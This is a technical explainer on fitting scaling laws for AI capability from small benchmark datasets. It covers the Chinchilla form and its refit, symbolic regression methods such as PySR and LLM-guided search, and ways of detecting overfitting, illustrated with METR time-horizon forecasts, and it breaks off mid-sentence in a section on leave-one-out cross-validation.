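# Fitting Interpretable Scaling Laws for AI Capability from Small Benchmark Datasets

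## What is a scaling law, and why is there so little data to fit one for capability?

A scaling law is a formula that relates an AI system's performance to quantities such as its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. Developers use these formulas to plan training runs that they can afford only once, and forecasters use them to estimate what larger or later systems will be able to do. Most scaling laws describe language models, and most predict loss, a measure of how badly a model guesses the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Fewer predict capability, which usually means the score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions in a field such as mathematics or programming. Data for fitting capability laws are scarce, partly because of cost and partly because of how the tests work.

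### The power law

Almost every scaling law builds on the power law, y = a·x^b, where a and b are free parameters that a researcher adjusts until the curve fits the data. As an invented example, let a = 8 and b = −1/3, and let x be a model's size in millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and y its loss. The loss is then 8 at x = 1, 4 at x = 8, and 2 at x = 64. On ordinary axes, the curve drops steeply and then flattens. The first seven million extra parameters reduce the loss by 4, and the next 56 million reduce it by only 2.

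Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log y = log a + b·log x

which is the equation of a straight line. In base 2 the three points become (0, 3), (3, 2) and (6, 1). Every 3 steps to the right go 1 step down, so the slope is −1/3, which is b, and the line meets the vertical axis at 3, which is the logarithm of 8. Extending the line to 9 on the horizontal axis, or 512 million parameters, gives a loss of 1. Each eightfold increase in size halves the loss, however large the model already is. That makes a power law very easy to extend, and also a little suspect, since loss cannot go on halving forever.

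In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers (the network design behind current language models) with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss followed power laws in model size, data and compute. The exponents were small. The exponent for size was about −0.076, so doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, and halving the loss through size alone would take roughly nine thousand times as many parameters. They saw no departure from the power laws at the upper end of the ranges they tested, though they noted that the loss must level off before it reaches zero.

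### The Chinchilla form

Two years later a DeepMind team put the flattening into the formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, the error that remains however large the model and its data. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text, roughly the part of the next word that nobody could guess from what came before. A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's finite size, and B/D^β the extra loss that comes from its finite training. Both of these terms are power laws, but adding E bends the line on logarithmic axes.

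The form is named after Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test what their fits implied. They had concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. Chinchilla beat Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters that was trained with the same amount of compute. Researchers have since proposed richer formulas for loss, but they still compare them with this one.

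A formula's skeleton is its structure before its constants have values. Symbolic regression, which the next section describes, uses a computer search to choose the skeleton. Hoffmann and colleagues instead chose theirs in advance, from a theoretical argument about where errors come from. That left five constants to fit, and the fit went wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) extracted 245 of the runs from a published chart, using the colour of each dot to get the run's loss, then excluded five outliers and refitted the same formula.

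| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

The original optimiser had stopped too early, as a lead author of the 2022 paper later confirmed. The body of that paper also rounds β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens, enough by itself to push the predictions visibly off the data.

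For a model with Chinchilla's size and training data, the 2022 constants give a loss of about 1.92 and the corrected ones about 1.97, a gap of under 3%. But further scaling could remove only 0.16 of that loss under the corrected formula, compared with 0.23 under the original. The optimal number of training tokens per parameter also differs, at about 70 with the original constants and about 20 with the corrected ones, which is the ratio Chinchilla had. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed over 50 papers on scaling laws and concluded that this is a general problem, since choices about the formula, the training set-up and the curve fitting can each change a study's conclusions.

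### Why benchmark scores are harder to fit than loss

Loss also has limits. A model that has learned nothing and assigns equal probability to each token in a 32,000-token vocabulary has a loss of about 10.4, and the Chinchilla form does not include this ceiling. The omission hardly matters for large training runs, whose losses are far below the ceiling, but benchmark scores often reach both their lower and upper limits.

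The lower limit is the guessing rate. MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, offers four answers to each question, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. The upper limit is 100%. A power law for the error rate respects neither of them: follow it towards small models and it soon predicts an error above 75%, then above 100%. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, use an S-shaped curve instead,

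score = γ + (1 − γ)/(1 + e^−η)

where γ is the guessing rate and η is a measure of skill that depends on the logarithms of model size and training tokens. With γ = 0.25, a skill of −4 gives a score of 26%, a skill of 0 gives 62.5%, and a skill of 4 gives 99%. Going on from 4 to 8 adds about one point. So a model near either end of the scale tells a researcher almost nothing about the slope, and only those in the middle stretch do much to fix the curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, make the same substitution for the error rate, putting a logistic function where the power law has a logarithm.

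Saturation also limits the data. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, began with one set of benchmarks, but as models improved, their scores crowded towards the top and stopped separating good models from better ones. Its maintainers sensibly replaced the benchmarks with harder ones, but this split the data series in two. Of the 285 models in Cai and colleagues' data, 168 have scores from the old version, 215 from the new one, and only 98 from both.

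Scores also depend on test conditions, such as the wording of the prompt, the order of the questions and how long the model may reason. The leaderboard made everyone use the same questions in the same order for this reason. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, takes the highest score that a model achieved across levels of thinking effort and across the companies that host it. This is a reasonable way to find a model's upper limit, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to be above their average, so models with more test runs gain a small advantage. Scores also need correcting for faulty questions. An earlier version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had errors in about 40% of the questions in its top tier, and Epoch AI rescales those scores so that the highest attainable score counts as 100%.

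### Three sources of data

The cleanest data come from grids of runs trained for the purpose. A team picks one training recipe, varies model size and the amount of data, and records the loss of every run. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, gathered five published grids of language models, which held 245, 232, 35, 238 and 400 rows after their filtering and averaging. The grid of 35 started with 104 rows from three text collections, but the constants of a scaling law hold only for one recipe and one kind of data, so Bryant and Liu kept the runs from a single collection. Most of these grids are larger than the usual scaling dataset, which *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) describes as a few dozen points.

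Grids are practical to train because their models are small. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted formulas to 302 runs from the largest public grid, which together used less than a tenth of the compute used to train Gopher. Models of that size would probably score close to chance on a demanding benchmark, so a grid can provide plenty of data about loss but little about capability.

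To fit scaling laws for capability, researchers use collections of models that others have already trained and released, usually between tens of models and about a hundred. Ruan and colleagues assembled 77 base models (models without the later training that turns them into assistants) from 21 families, where a family is a set of models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes. Most families include only three to five sizes, which is few points for fitting even a straight line, with its two free parameters. Cai and colleagues collected 285 models, but these came from 170 families, so each family has fewer than two models on average. Families also differ in their data and methods, so a single curve fitted to all of them mixes the effect of scale with the effect of everything else their developers did differently.

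The last source is the series of frontier models, the most capable systems at each date. Developers of systems such as GPT-4 have not published how much compute they used, so forecasters often put the release date on the horizontal axis instead. The vertical axis may be a benchmark score or a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. The evaluation organisation METR publishes the best-known series of time horizons. Only a handful of models a year improve on everything before them, so such a series often has one or two dozen points, and nobody can add more by paying for extra training runs. Including older models helps little because few benchmark results exist for them. Epoch AI, which has scores for 264 models on 59 benchmarks, leaves out models from before 2023 for this reason.

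### Effective sample size

Some of these datasets look much bigger than they are. If researchers test 55 models on 200 tasks, they get 11,000 scores but only 55 different values of model size, and any formula based on model size must be fitted to those 55 values. The 200 scores of a single model are also correlated. If its developer used unusually good training data, for example, most of them will be higher than its size would suggest.

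The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that a dataset is really worth. Statisticians have a standard approximation for it. With n models, m scores for each, and a correlation ρ between the errors that a formula makes on any two scores of the same model, it is

n·m / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

If the correlation ρ is 0, the scores are independent and all 11,000 count. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 reduces them to the equivalent of about 530 independent scores. That number falls to about 109 at ρ = 0.5 and to exactly 55 at ρ = 1.

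In real data, scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated. Ruan and colleagues found that one underlying dimension accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between their 77 models, and three accounted for about 97%. A ninth or tenth benchmark of the same sort would mostly repeat what the others had already measured. Model families reduce the amount of independent data further, because models in the same family share their developer's choices. In the statistical theory Cai and colleagues develop for their method, the error in the estimated constants shrinks with the square root of the number of families, so the relevant sample size in their dataset is the 170 families rather than the roughly two thousand individual scores.

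The difference between rows and independent points matters for any method that compares many candidate formulas. Eight constants seem few for 11,000 rows, but they are a lot to fit to 55 independent points, or 20.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

Interpolation means predicting inside the range of the fitted data, such as estimating the loss of a 2-billion-parameter model from runs at 1 and 4 billion. Extrapolation means predicting outside that range. A forecast is nearly always an extrapolation, because the model of interest is bigger than any in the dataset or does not exist yet. When the horizontal axis is calendar time, a forecast is always an extrapolation.

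Videau and colleagues used two grids of training runs to compare the Chinchilla form's error inside and far outside the range used for fitting. They held back some runs at random from inside each grid, and a few with both more parameters and more data than any run used for fitting. The average error was 0.77% inside and 2.46% far outside on one grid, and 0.81% inside and 5.17% far outside on the other. The far-outside sets contain only seven and three runs, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the direction is as expected. An error of 5% is larger than it sounds, because most of the loss is E, which no amount of training removes. At Chinchilla's scale, under the corrected constants, a 5% error in the total loss would be about two thirds of the reduction that further scaling could still achieve.

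Scaling laws that fit the same data equally well can still extrapolate very differently. Mlodozeniec and Frei fitted the Chinchilla form to four published sets of runs by the standard procedure, then searched for other values of its five constants that matched the same runs at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest training compute in the data, the fits differed by factors of between 14 and 146 in the compute required to reach a given loss. Some of that spread comes from the standard procedure, which missed the best possible fit on these datasets by 2% to 180%. Better optimisation would not remove all of it, because on an artificial dataset, two fits that they proved were within 1% of the optimum still differed by a factor of about 75 in the compute they implied.

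## How does symbolic regression search for a formula?

In symbolic regression, a program takes a table of inputs and outputs, tries many formula skeletons instead of one, fits the constants in each, and keeps the short closed-form formulas that match the data well. Researchers usually compare newer methods against PySR, an open-source package by Miles Cranmer.

### Formulas as trees

A search program has to store formulas in a form that it can cut up and reassemble. The usual form is an expression tree, with variables and constants at the ends of the branches and operators where the branches meet. The power law y = 8·x^(−1/3) looks like this:

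```
      ×
     / \
    8   ^
       / \
      x   −1/3
```

The program evaluates the tree from the bottom up, raising x to the power −1/3 and then multiplying the result by 8. By default, PySR measures complexity by counting the nodes in the tree, and this formula has five. The Chinchilla form has thirteen, made up of two variables, five constants and six operators.

The number of possible trees grows very quickly with the number of nodes. With five operators (+, −, ×, ÷ and ^), one variable and a placeholder for constants, a tree with m operators has m + 1 leaves, and there are C(m)·5^m·2^(m+1) different trees, where C(m) counts the possible branching shapes. That gives 400 trees with five nodes, 10,000 with seven, 264 million with thirteen and about 5×10^20 with twenty-nine. Many are duplicates, such as x + c and c + x, but even without them the larger numbers are unmanageable, so beyond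 about a dozen nodes a program has to search selectively.

### How PySR evolves its formulas

PySR's search imitates natural selection. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) gives pseudocode for it, with 40 separate populations of 1,000 formulas each. Every formula starts as a random tree of three nodes, such as 3.2 + x.

The program draws 12 formulas at random from a population and holds a tournament among them. With probability 0.9 it picks the formula with the lowest error. Otherwise it discards that formula and repeats the process with the rest, so it occasionally picks one with a higher error. It then copies the winner and usually mutates the copy. A mutation may change a constant, swap one operator for another, insert or add a node, or replace a whole branch with a single variable. For instance, changing the × in the tree above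 to + gives 8 + x^(−1/3). About 1% of the time, the program instead runs two tournaments and swaps branches between the winners, which is called crossover.

Each new formula replaces the oldest member of the population rather than the worst. This rule, which Cranmer borrowed from work on neural network design, stops one early success from filling the population with near-copies. The program also prevents this by multiplying each formula's error by a factor that grows with the number of recent formulas of the same complexity. If there are many recent nine-node formulas, for example, five-node and fifteen-node formulas can win more easily. The paper also describes simulated annealing, in which a mutation that increases the error may still be kept, with a probability that shrinks as the round goes on.

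After 300,000 such steps, the program simplifies the formulas algebraically. It waits that long because the search can reach some useful formulas by mutating a useless one. In Cranmer's example, x·x − x·x simplifies to zero, but one more mutation could turn it into x·x − x·y.

The program then uses a standard numerical optimiser to adjust each formula's constants to reduce the error, while the skeleton stays fixed. With badly chosen constants, a correct skeleton fits poorly and the search discards it as it would a wrong one. In the original Chinchilla paper, an optimiser that stopped too early spoiled one fit. The same failure can happen to any candidate in a symbolic regression run without anyone noticing.

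The last step is migration. The program keeps a "hall of fame" of the most accurate formula found so far at each complexity. It replaces about 5% of each population with formulas from the hall of fame and another 5% with the best formulas from the other populations, then the cycle repeats. PySR's *API Reference* lists smaller defaults for the current version, with 31 populations of 27 formulas, 100 rounds and no annealing. Those settings still work out to about three million attempted changes per run, which gives the search many chances to fit the noise in a dataset of 20 rows.

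PySR outputs the Pareto front, the formulas in the hall of fame that are more accurate than every simpler formula. Cranmer tested the search on nine laws that scientists had originally found from data, among them Kepler's third law and Hubble's law, with five runs for each and up to an hour per run. For seven of the nine, the true law was on PySR's front in all five runs. PySR never found the other two, Planck's law of radiation and the Rydberg formula. The next best program found the true law in 22 of its 45 runs, though Cranmer points out that an author is likely to run his own package more smoothly than other people's. One of the seven successes was Leavitt's law, which relates the brightness of certain stars to their period and comes from a 1912 paper on 25 stars, about as many data points as a series of frontier models has.

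### Choosing one formula from the front

Cranmer counted a run as a success if the true law was anywhere on the front, and judged this by eye. In real use nobody knows the true law, so PySR has a rule for picking one formula. The 2023 paper does not define the rule, and a comment in its sample code mentions only an expression that "balances complexity and error". The rule goes back to *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020), which used an older program called Eureqa and chose the formula with the largest fractional drop in error per unit of added complexity.

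The current documentation gives the same idea with one addition. Going up the front from the simplest formula, each one gets a score

score = ln(previous error / this error) / (this complexity − previous complexity)

and PySR picks the highest score among the formulas whose error is at most 1.5 times the lowest on the front.

PySR's home page, *Discover Mathematical Laws from Data*, shows a search on 100 invented points that follow y = 2.5382·cos(x₃) + x₀² − 0.5 exactly. A constant has an error of 42.354 at complexity 1, and x₀² has an error of 3.437 at complexity 3. The score of x₀² is therefore ln(42.354/3.437)/2 = 1.256, which matches the printed value. PySR nevertheless picks a ten-node formula with zero error. No other formula has an error within 1.5 times that, so the score of x₀² doesn't affect the choice.

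### A worked example with eight points

Scaling data has noise, so take the power law above, y = 8·x^(−1/3), at eight values of x and disturb each result a little:

| x | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True y | 8.00 | 6.35 | 5.04 | 4.00 | 3.17 | 2.52 | 2.00 | 1.59 |
| Noisy y | 8.2 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

Suppose a search over the noisy values considers four formulas, each with constants that minimise the mean squared error, which is PySR's default measure:

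| Formula | Complexity | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.09 | 1 | 4.484 | – |
| 2.54 + 6.22/x | 5 | 0.437 | not on the front |
| 8.05·x^(−0.338) | 5 | 0.0213 | 1.34 |
| 0.39 + 7.72·x^(−0.374) | 7 | 0.0189 | 0.06 |

There is no entry at complexity 3 because the best formula of that size, 10.0/x, has an error of 4.485, slightly worse than the constant's. The formula 2.54 + 6.22/x is excluded because the power law is equally simple and much more accurate. The power law's score is ln(4.484/0.0213)/4 = 1.34. An offset reduces the error by another 11% but adds two nodes, so its score is only ln(0.0213/0.0189)/2 = 0.06. Both formulas have errors within 1.5 times the lowest, so PySR picks the one with the higher score, the power law, with constants close to the true 8 and −1/3.

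The choice matters for extrapolation. At x = 4,096, 32 times the largest x in the data, the power law predicts 0.49 and the version with an offset predicts 0.74. The true value is 0.50.

The rule worked well because the true law has no offset. Loss curves do have one, the irreducible loss E, and the rule could easily discard it because it requires a large drop in error for every node. If even the largest models in a dataset have losses far above E, including E may improve the fit as little as the constant 0.39 does in the table, and PySR would then report a plain power law.

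The 1.5 threshold has the opposite weakness. A seventh-degree polynomial can pass exactly through any eight points with different values of x. Written in nested form, as c₀ + x·(c₁ + x·(c₂ + …)), it takes 29 nodes, one fewer than PySR's default maximum of 30. If the search found it, its error of zero would disqualify every other formula on the front. Milder overfitting is more likely. Fitting k constants to n noisy points absorbs roughly a fraction k/n of the noise even when the constants mean nothing. With eight points, a formula with two constants therefore leaves about 6/8 of the noise and one with four leaves about 4/8, a ratio of 1.5. So two useless constants are enough, on average, to put a correct two-constant formula at the edge of disqualification. With 800 points, the same two constants would change the error by only about a quarter of one percent. The rule is much safer on large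 datasets, and it is best to read the whole front.

### What the user decides

PySR leaves a good deal to the person running it, and some of the settings decide the answer before the search begins.

The most obvious choice is which operators to allow. By default, PySR uses only +, −, × and ÷, so it cannot produce a power law with a fitted exponent unless the user adds ^, or a logarithm and an exponential. But each added operator multiplies the number of possible trees. PySR's *Tuning and Workflow Tips* recommends using as few operators as possible and avoiding redundant ones, such as a square alongside a general power.

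The operator ^ also needs its own limits, because without them the search can put any expression in an exponent. PySR's *Features and Options* shows how to permit only a single constant or variable there, so that (x + 3)^5.5 is allowed but 5.5^(x + 3) is not. Users can also forbid nesting, such as an exponential inside an exponential.

The maximum size and the weights in the complexity count determine how much the search restricts long formulas. A user can count each constant as 2 instead of 1, which makes sense for small datasets, where constants cause most of the overfitting. With that weight, the power law in the example has complexity 7 and the version with an offset has 10. PySR also has a setting for a fixed penalty per node, but its default is zero. It instead relies on balancing complexities within each population, which spreads the search over all sizes but does not itself favour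 short formulas.

The user also chooses how the program measures error. Mean squared error on raw values weights the largest values most heavily. In the eight-point example, the first two points account for more than half of the power law's total squared error. A user who cares about percentage errors should fit the logarithm of y or weight each point by its uncertainty.

Researchers can use constraints to add outside knowledge to the search, such as the belief that loss never rises with more training data. *PySR* has no simple switch for this, but the guide *pysr configs* shows how to write a custom error function that computes the formula's derivative and adds a penalty where the derivative has the wrong sign. This penalty discourages formulas that slope the wrong way but doesn't exclude them, so the user still has to check the final formula, particularly outside the range of the data.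 PySR also accepts a template, in which the user fixes part of the formula and leaves the rest to the search. For example, the user could fix the form E + f(N) + g(D) and let the program find f and g.

### Genetic, exhaustive and Bayesian alternatives

gplearn, an older Python package, also evolves expression trees through tournaments, mutation and crossover, but it keeps a single population and has no optimiser for constants. A constant begins as a random draw and changes only when evolution replaces it, so a correct skeleton can die out before the right numbers come along. That probably explains much of its weak record. Yao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SymbolicLM*, ran many programs on 119 physics equations and counted an equation as solved if the formula's worst relative error on test points was within a set tolerance. gplearn solved 22% of them, and PySR 64%.

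For short formulas, a program can skip evolution, list every skeleton up to a certain size and fit them all. Only the fitting of constants then depends on chance. The standard example is Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira's Exhaustive Symbolic Regression, which ranks formulas by description length, the number of bits needed to write down the formula, its constants and the errors it leaves. A longer formula takes more bits to write down, but a better fit reduces the bits needed for the errors.

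In the eight-point example, each node takes log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits, because there are seven symbols to choose from (five operators, x and a constant). Each fitted constant takes about ½·log₂ n, which is 1.5 bits for n = 8. The errors take (n/2)·log₂(error) bits, up to a term that is the same for every formula. Adding an offset to the power law requires two more nodes and one more constant, 7.1 bits in all, and reduces the bits for the errors by 4·log₂(0.0213/0.0189), or 0.7. The power law's total is therefore 6.4 bits lower. Unlike PySR's score, this measure depends on the number of data points. With 80 points and the same two errors, the offset would add 8.8 bits and save 7, so the two formulas would be nearly tied.

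A Bayesian search starts with a prior, which gives each formula a probability before any data come in, and then updates those probabilities. The program moves through the space of trees, accepting or rejecting changes so that it spends time on each formula in proportion to its updated probability. Description length is closely related, because a length of b bits corresponds to a probability of 2^(−b), and a difference of 6.4 bits to odds of about 85 to 1. Guimerà and colleagues (2020) built a system of this type whose prior comes from a collection of existing formulas. The main advantage of Bayesian search for small datasets is that it produces a weighted set of formulas, so a forecaster can see how far the plausible ones diverge. The odds depend on the prior, though, and with eight data points its influence is large.

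### Networks that output formulas

All of these methods start from scratch on each new dataset. Some researchers have tried to do the heavy computation once, by training a transformer on a huge number of generated formulas, with points sampled from each, so that it learns to turn points directly into a formula. Two well-known examples are NeSymReS, which outputs a skeleton and leaves the constants to a numerical optimiser, and E2E, which outputs the skeleton and constants together.

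Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-trained Symbolic Regression*, tested five such systems on 144 known formulas, with 255 points for each. They sampled the points from inside or outside the numerical range used to train the network. PySR recovered just over 45% of the formulas in every condition. NeSymReS recovered 31% inside its training range and fewer outside it. E2E recovered almost none, even though its predictions were accurate on new points from the same range.

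A formula can fit its data well and still be useless for forecasting. In one of their illustrations, the correct formula was F = q·E, the force on a charge in an electric field. Given data from a narrow part of its training range, E2E returned 1.01·q·E + 0.002·q⁴ + 0.002·E³. The extra terms are negligible near the data, but the q⁴ term alone adds 20 to a force of 100 when q and E are both 10, and 200,000 to a force of 10,000 when both are 100.

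In a simpler test, with the formula y = x², Voigt and colleagues found that shifting or rescaling the inputs, or adding noise, also made recovery worse. Scaling datasets would have this problem because parameter counts in the billions are far outside any range that these networks train on. A user would have to rescale the data first, and the result might depend on how they did it.

### What language models add

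A general-purpose language model learns from physics textbooks in its training data, for example, that growth often levels off. Researchers have tried several ways to use that knowledge in symbolic regression. LaSR, for instance, uses a language model to extract reusable concepts from the best formulas found so far, then feeds those concepts back into the search. It is still unclear how much of the search the language model should do.

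Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search*, compared ways of dividing the work between a language model and conventional software. In their system, LLM-PySR, the language model (GPT-5.1) only controls the search. It reads a description of the variables and the results of earlier rounds, then proposes which variables and operators to use, which transformations to try and how deep the expression trees may go. PySR searches within those limits, and fixed numerical criteria determine which formulas are kept. In the "equation author" variant, the model writes the formula skeletons and a solver fits the constants. In the "candidate decider" variant, PySR generates formulas and the model judges them. Xie and colleagues also ran plain PySR and two existing systems, LLM-SR and DrSR, in which language models do most of the searching.

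The main test used 74 equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, with up to 500 training points each. Accuracy in the table is the average share of test points that a formula predicted to within 10%. Normalised error is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the data, so a formula that always predicts the mean has an error of about 1.

| System | Accuracy | Normalised error | Tokens per equation |
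|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-PySR (controller) | 0.958 | 0.034 | 91,000 |
| Candidate decider | 0.952 | 0.030 | 103,000 |
| Plain PySR | 0.922 | 0.104 | none |
| Equation author | 0.892 | 0.387 | 450,000 |
| LLM-SR | 0.892 | 0.051 | 2,208,000 |
| DrSR | 0.665 | 0.169 | 2,835,000 |

A language model seems to help when it sets up the search and hurt when it writes the equations. The margins are modest, however. The standard deviation of accuracy across equations was 0.17 for LLM-PySR and 0.24 for plain PySR, several times the gap between their averages. Xie and colleagues prefer the controller to the decider, although the decider's average error is slightly lower. The better argument for the controller is its consistency, since its normalised error has a standard deviation of 0.023, compared with 0.135 for the decider. The controller also uses about 4% as many tokens as LLM-SR.

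Their theoretical analysis is more useful for small datasets than the benchmark. They bound the gap between the formula that a search returns and the best formula it could have found, up to constant factors, by

B + √((C + Λ + log(1/δ))/n) + η

B is the error from ruling out the right formula by restricting the search, C is the complexity of the set of formulas that remain, Λ is a penalty for using the data to choose the restriction, and η is the shortfall from stopping the search before it finds the best fit. δ is the probability that the bound fails. Plain PySR has B = 0 but a larger C. Because C is divided by n, a restriction can help much more with 20 data points than with 500. But B does not shrink as n grows, so more data cannot fix a wrong restriction. Nobody can calculate B or C for a real problem, so the bound shows the direction of these effects but not their size.

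Xie and colleagues did run one test on a dataset of about the right size. They gave the system early measurements from 41 lithium-ion batteries, with another 43 for validation, and asked for a formula for how many charging cycles a battery would last. LLM-PySR chose one measurement, d, the largest drop in the discharge curve between cycles 10 and 100, and returned

log₁₀(cycles) = 3.208 − 9.535·d + 4.475·|0.0411 − d|

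which is two straight lines that meet at d = 0.0411, with slopes of about −14.0 below that point and −5.1 above it. On 40 further batteries the typical error was 0.077 in log₁₀ units, or around 20% of the battery's life. That is a respectable result from four constants and 41 batteries, though Xie and colleagues had 11 carefully engineered measurements to offer the search, and picking good inputs is often the hard part.

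SymbolicLM instead trains the language model to do the regression itself. Yao and colleagues generated 160,000 equations, assigned the variables physical quantities with consistent units, and trained a model to read a list of data points and write the formula. They then used reinforcement learning, where the model produces eight answers to each problem and learns from their relative rewards. An answer that fails to parse or mixes incompatible units gets no reward. The others are rewarded for resembling the correct skeleton, matching it exactly and fitting the numbers. In a further stage at test time, called SymbolicSGA, the model revises its five best formulas over several rounds while an optimiser fits the constants.

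On Yao and colleagues' own benchmark, the share of equations solved rose from 1% for Qwen3-8B, an untrained general-purpose model, to 44% after the first stage of training, 46% after reinforcement learning and 55% with the revision rounds. PySR solved 51%, so the trained model passed it only when the revision rounds let it search as well. On the 119 physics equations, the model solved 64.7% and PySR 63.9%, a difference of one equation. On a third benchmark, made of equations rearranged into unfamiliar forms, the model led by 41% to 34%. Yao and colleagues call this measure symbolic recovery, but it only checks numerical accuracy on test points. In their introduction, they also claim exact skeleton accuracy of 58% on the physics equations, but this figure does not appear in their main results.

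### Recalling instead of discovering

Most of the equations in these benchmarks are famous, and a language model has seen them before. Given columns labeled mass, distance and force, it can write down Newton's law of gravitation without using the numbers. Xie and colleagues found signs of this on seven harder formulas. Systems that used a language model to write the equations were nearly perfect on formulas with a standard form, such as one describing an oscillator, but did far worse on unusual ones for bacterial growth and for how materials stretch under stress. The researchers attribute the drop to the models forcing data into familiar templates.

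Yao and colleagues avoided the simplest form of recall by having their program invent the training equations and assign physical quantities to them at random. Telling the model what the variables meant raised the share solved only from 43.0% to 43.8%, which suggests that it was working mostly from the numbers. Their improvement on the rearranged equations also suggests this.

The problem is hard to avoid for AI scaling laws because any recent language model was trained on text about power laws and the Chinchilla form, and probably on some of the published losses and benchmark scores. If it proposes the Chinchilla form when given columns labelled "parameters", "tokens" and "loss", the proposal adds no evidence for that formula. Hiding the column names would help, and so would confining the model to the controller's role, although even a controller may include ^ among the operators because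 its training data contained power laws. Including ^ may be right, but it is still an assumption built into the search, like any operator list that a person writes by hand.

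## How can you tell a real regularity from an overfitted formula?

An overfitted formula matches the noise in the data it was fitted to, so it does much worse on new data. A real regularity also holds on data that played no part in finding it. With thousands of data points, a researcher can set some aside at the start and test the finished formula on them. With 20 points, the researcher can set aside only a few, and the test result is very noisy. Statisticians have several methods for dealing with this problem, each of which catches some kinds of overfitting and misses others.

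### Four causes

The familiar cause of overfitting is too many constants. As the eight-point example showed, fitting k constants to n points absorbs about k/n of the noise, which leaves a squared error of about (n − k)/n of the noise variance. On fresh measurements at the same values of x, the squared error is (n + k)/n of the noise variance. With 2 constants and 100 points, the squared error is only 4% higher on new data than on the fitted points. With 4 constants and 8 points, it is three times as high.

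Trying many skeletons also causes overfitting, and counting constants does not reveal it. With 20 models and 1,000 candidate variables unrelated to their scores, a straight line in the best-fitting variable will typically explain about 46% of the variation in the scores, with just two constants. With 200 models, it would explain about 5%. Many of the three million changes in a default PySR run produce near-copies of one another, so there are far fewer independent tries, but still plenty for a formula to fit well by chance.

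A researcher who picks the formula with the lowest estimated error and reports that estimate will usually report an error that is too low. Suppose ten formulas predict equally well, and the researcher can estimate the error of each to within about 10%. If the estimates are independent, the lowest will be about 15% below the true error on average. This happens even if the estimates came from held-out data, because that data helped to choose the formula.

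Related models can make a formula look good even if it is simple and wasn't found by searching through many candidates. Suppose a dataset contains a base model and five fine-tuned versions of it, all the same size. A random split will usually put some of them in the data used to fit the formula and some in the data used to test it. Whatever made the base model unusual, such as very good training data, carries over to the fine-tuned versions. A formula that fits this effect in the first group will therefore also predict it in the second, and the test score will mostly measure how similar the related models are.

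### Forecasts from six models

Six models from the table of time horizons that METR (2026) published in January are enough to illustrate most of these problems, though the illustration is not a METR result.

| Model | Release date | Horizon (minutes) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
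| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 101 | 58–170 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

Let y be the base-2 logarithm of the horizon in minutes, so that adding 1 to y doubles the horizon, and let s be the time since GPT-4's release in hundreds of days. Ordinary least squares gives these three formulas. The typical error is the root-mean-square residual on the fitted points, converted to a percentage.

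| Fit | Formula for y | Typical error | Forecast for 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, all six models | 1.70 + 0.656·s | 21% | 25 hours |
| Line, without GPT-4 | 0.09 + 0.848·s | 18% | 50 hours |
| Quadratic, all six models | 1.80 + 0.454·s + 0.0224·s² | 17% | 69 hours |

The first line has a doubling time of about 152 days and the second about 118. All three formulas fit their own data about equally well, but their forecasts for a year after Opus 4.5 differ by a factor of 2.7. The choice of rows also affects the doubling time. METR's table also lists a later version of GPT-4, from November 2023, with a horizon of 3.6 minutes, and adding it to the six gives a doubling time of 138 days.

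### Leave-one-out and leverage

Leave-one-out cross-validation removes each data point in turn, refits the formula to the rest and scores its prediction of the missing point. For a formula that is linear in its constants, nobody needs to do the refitting. Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, uses an exact shortcut that dates from 1974: the miss on a removed point is

e/(1 − h)

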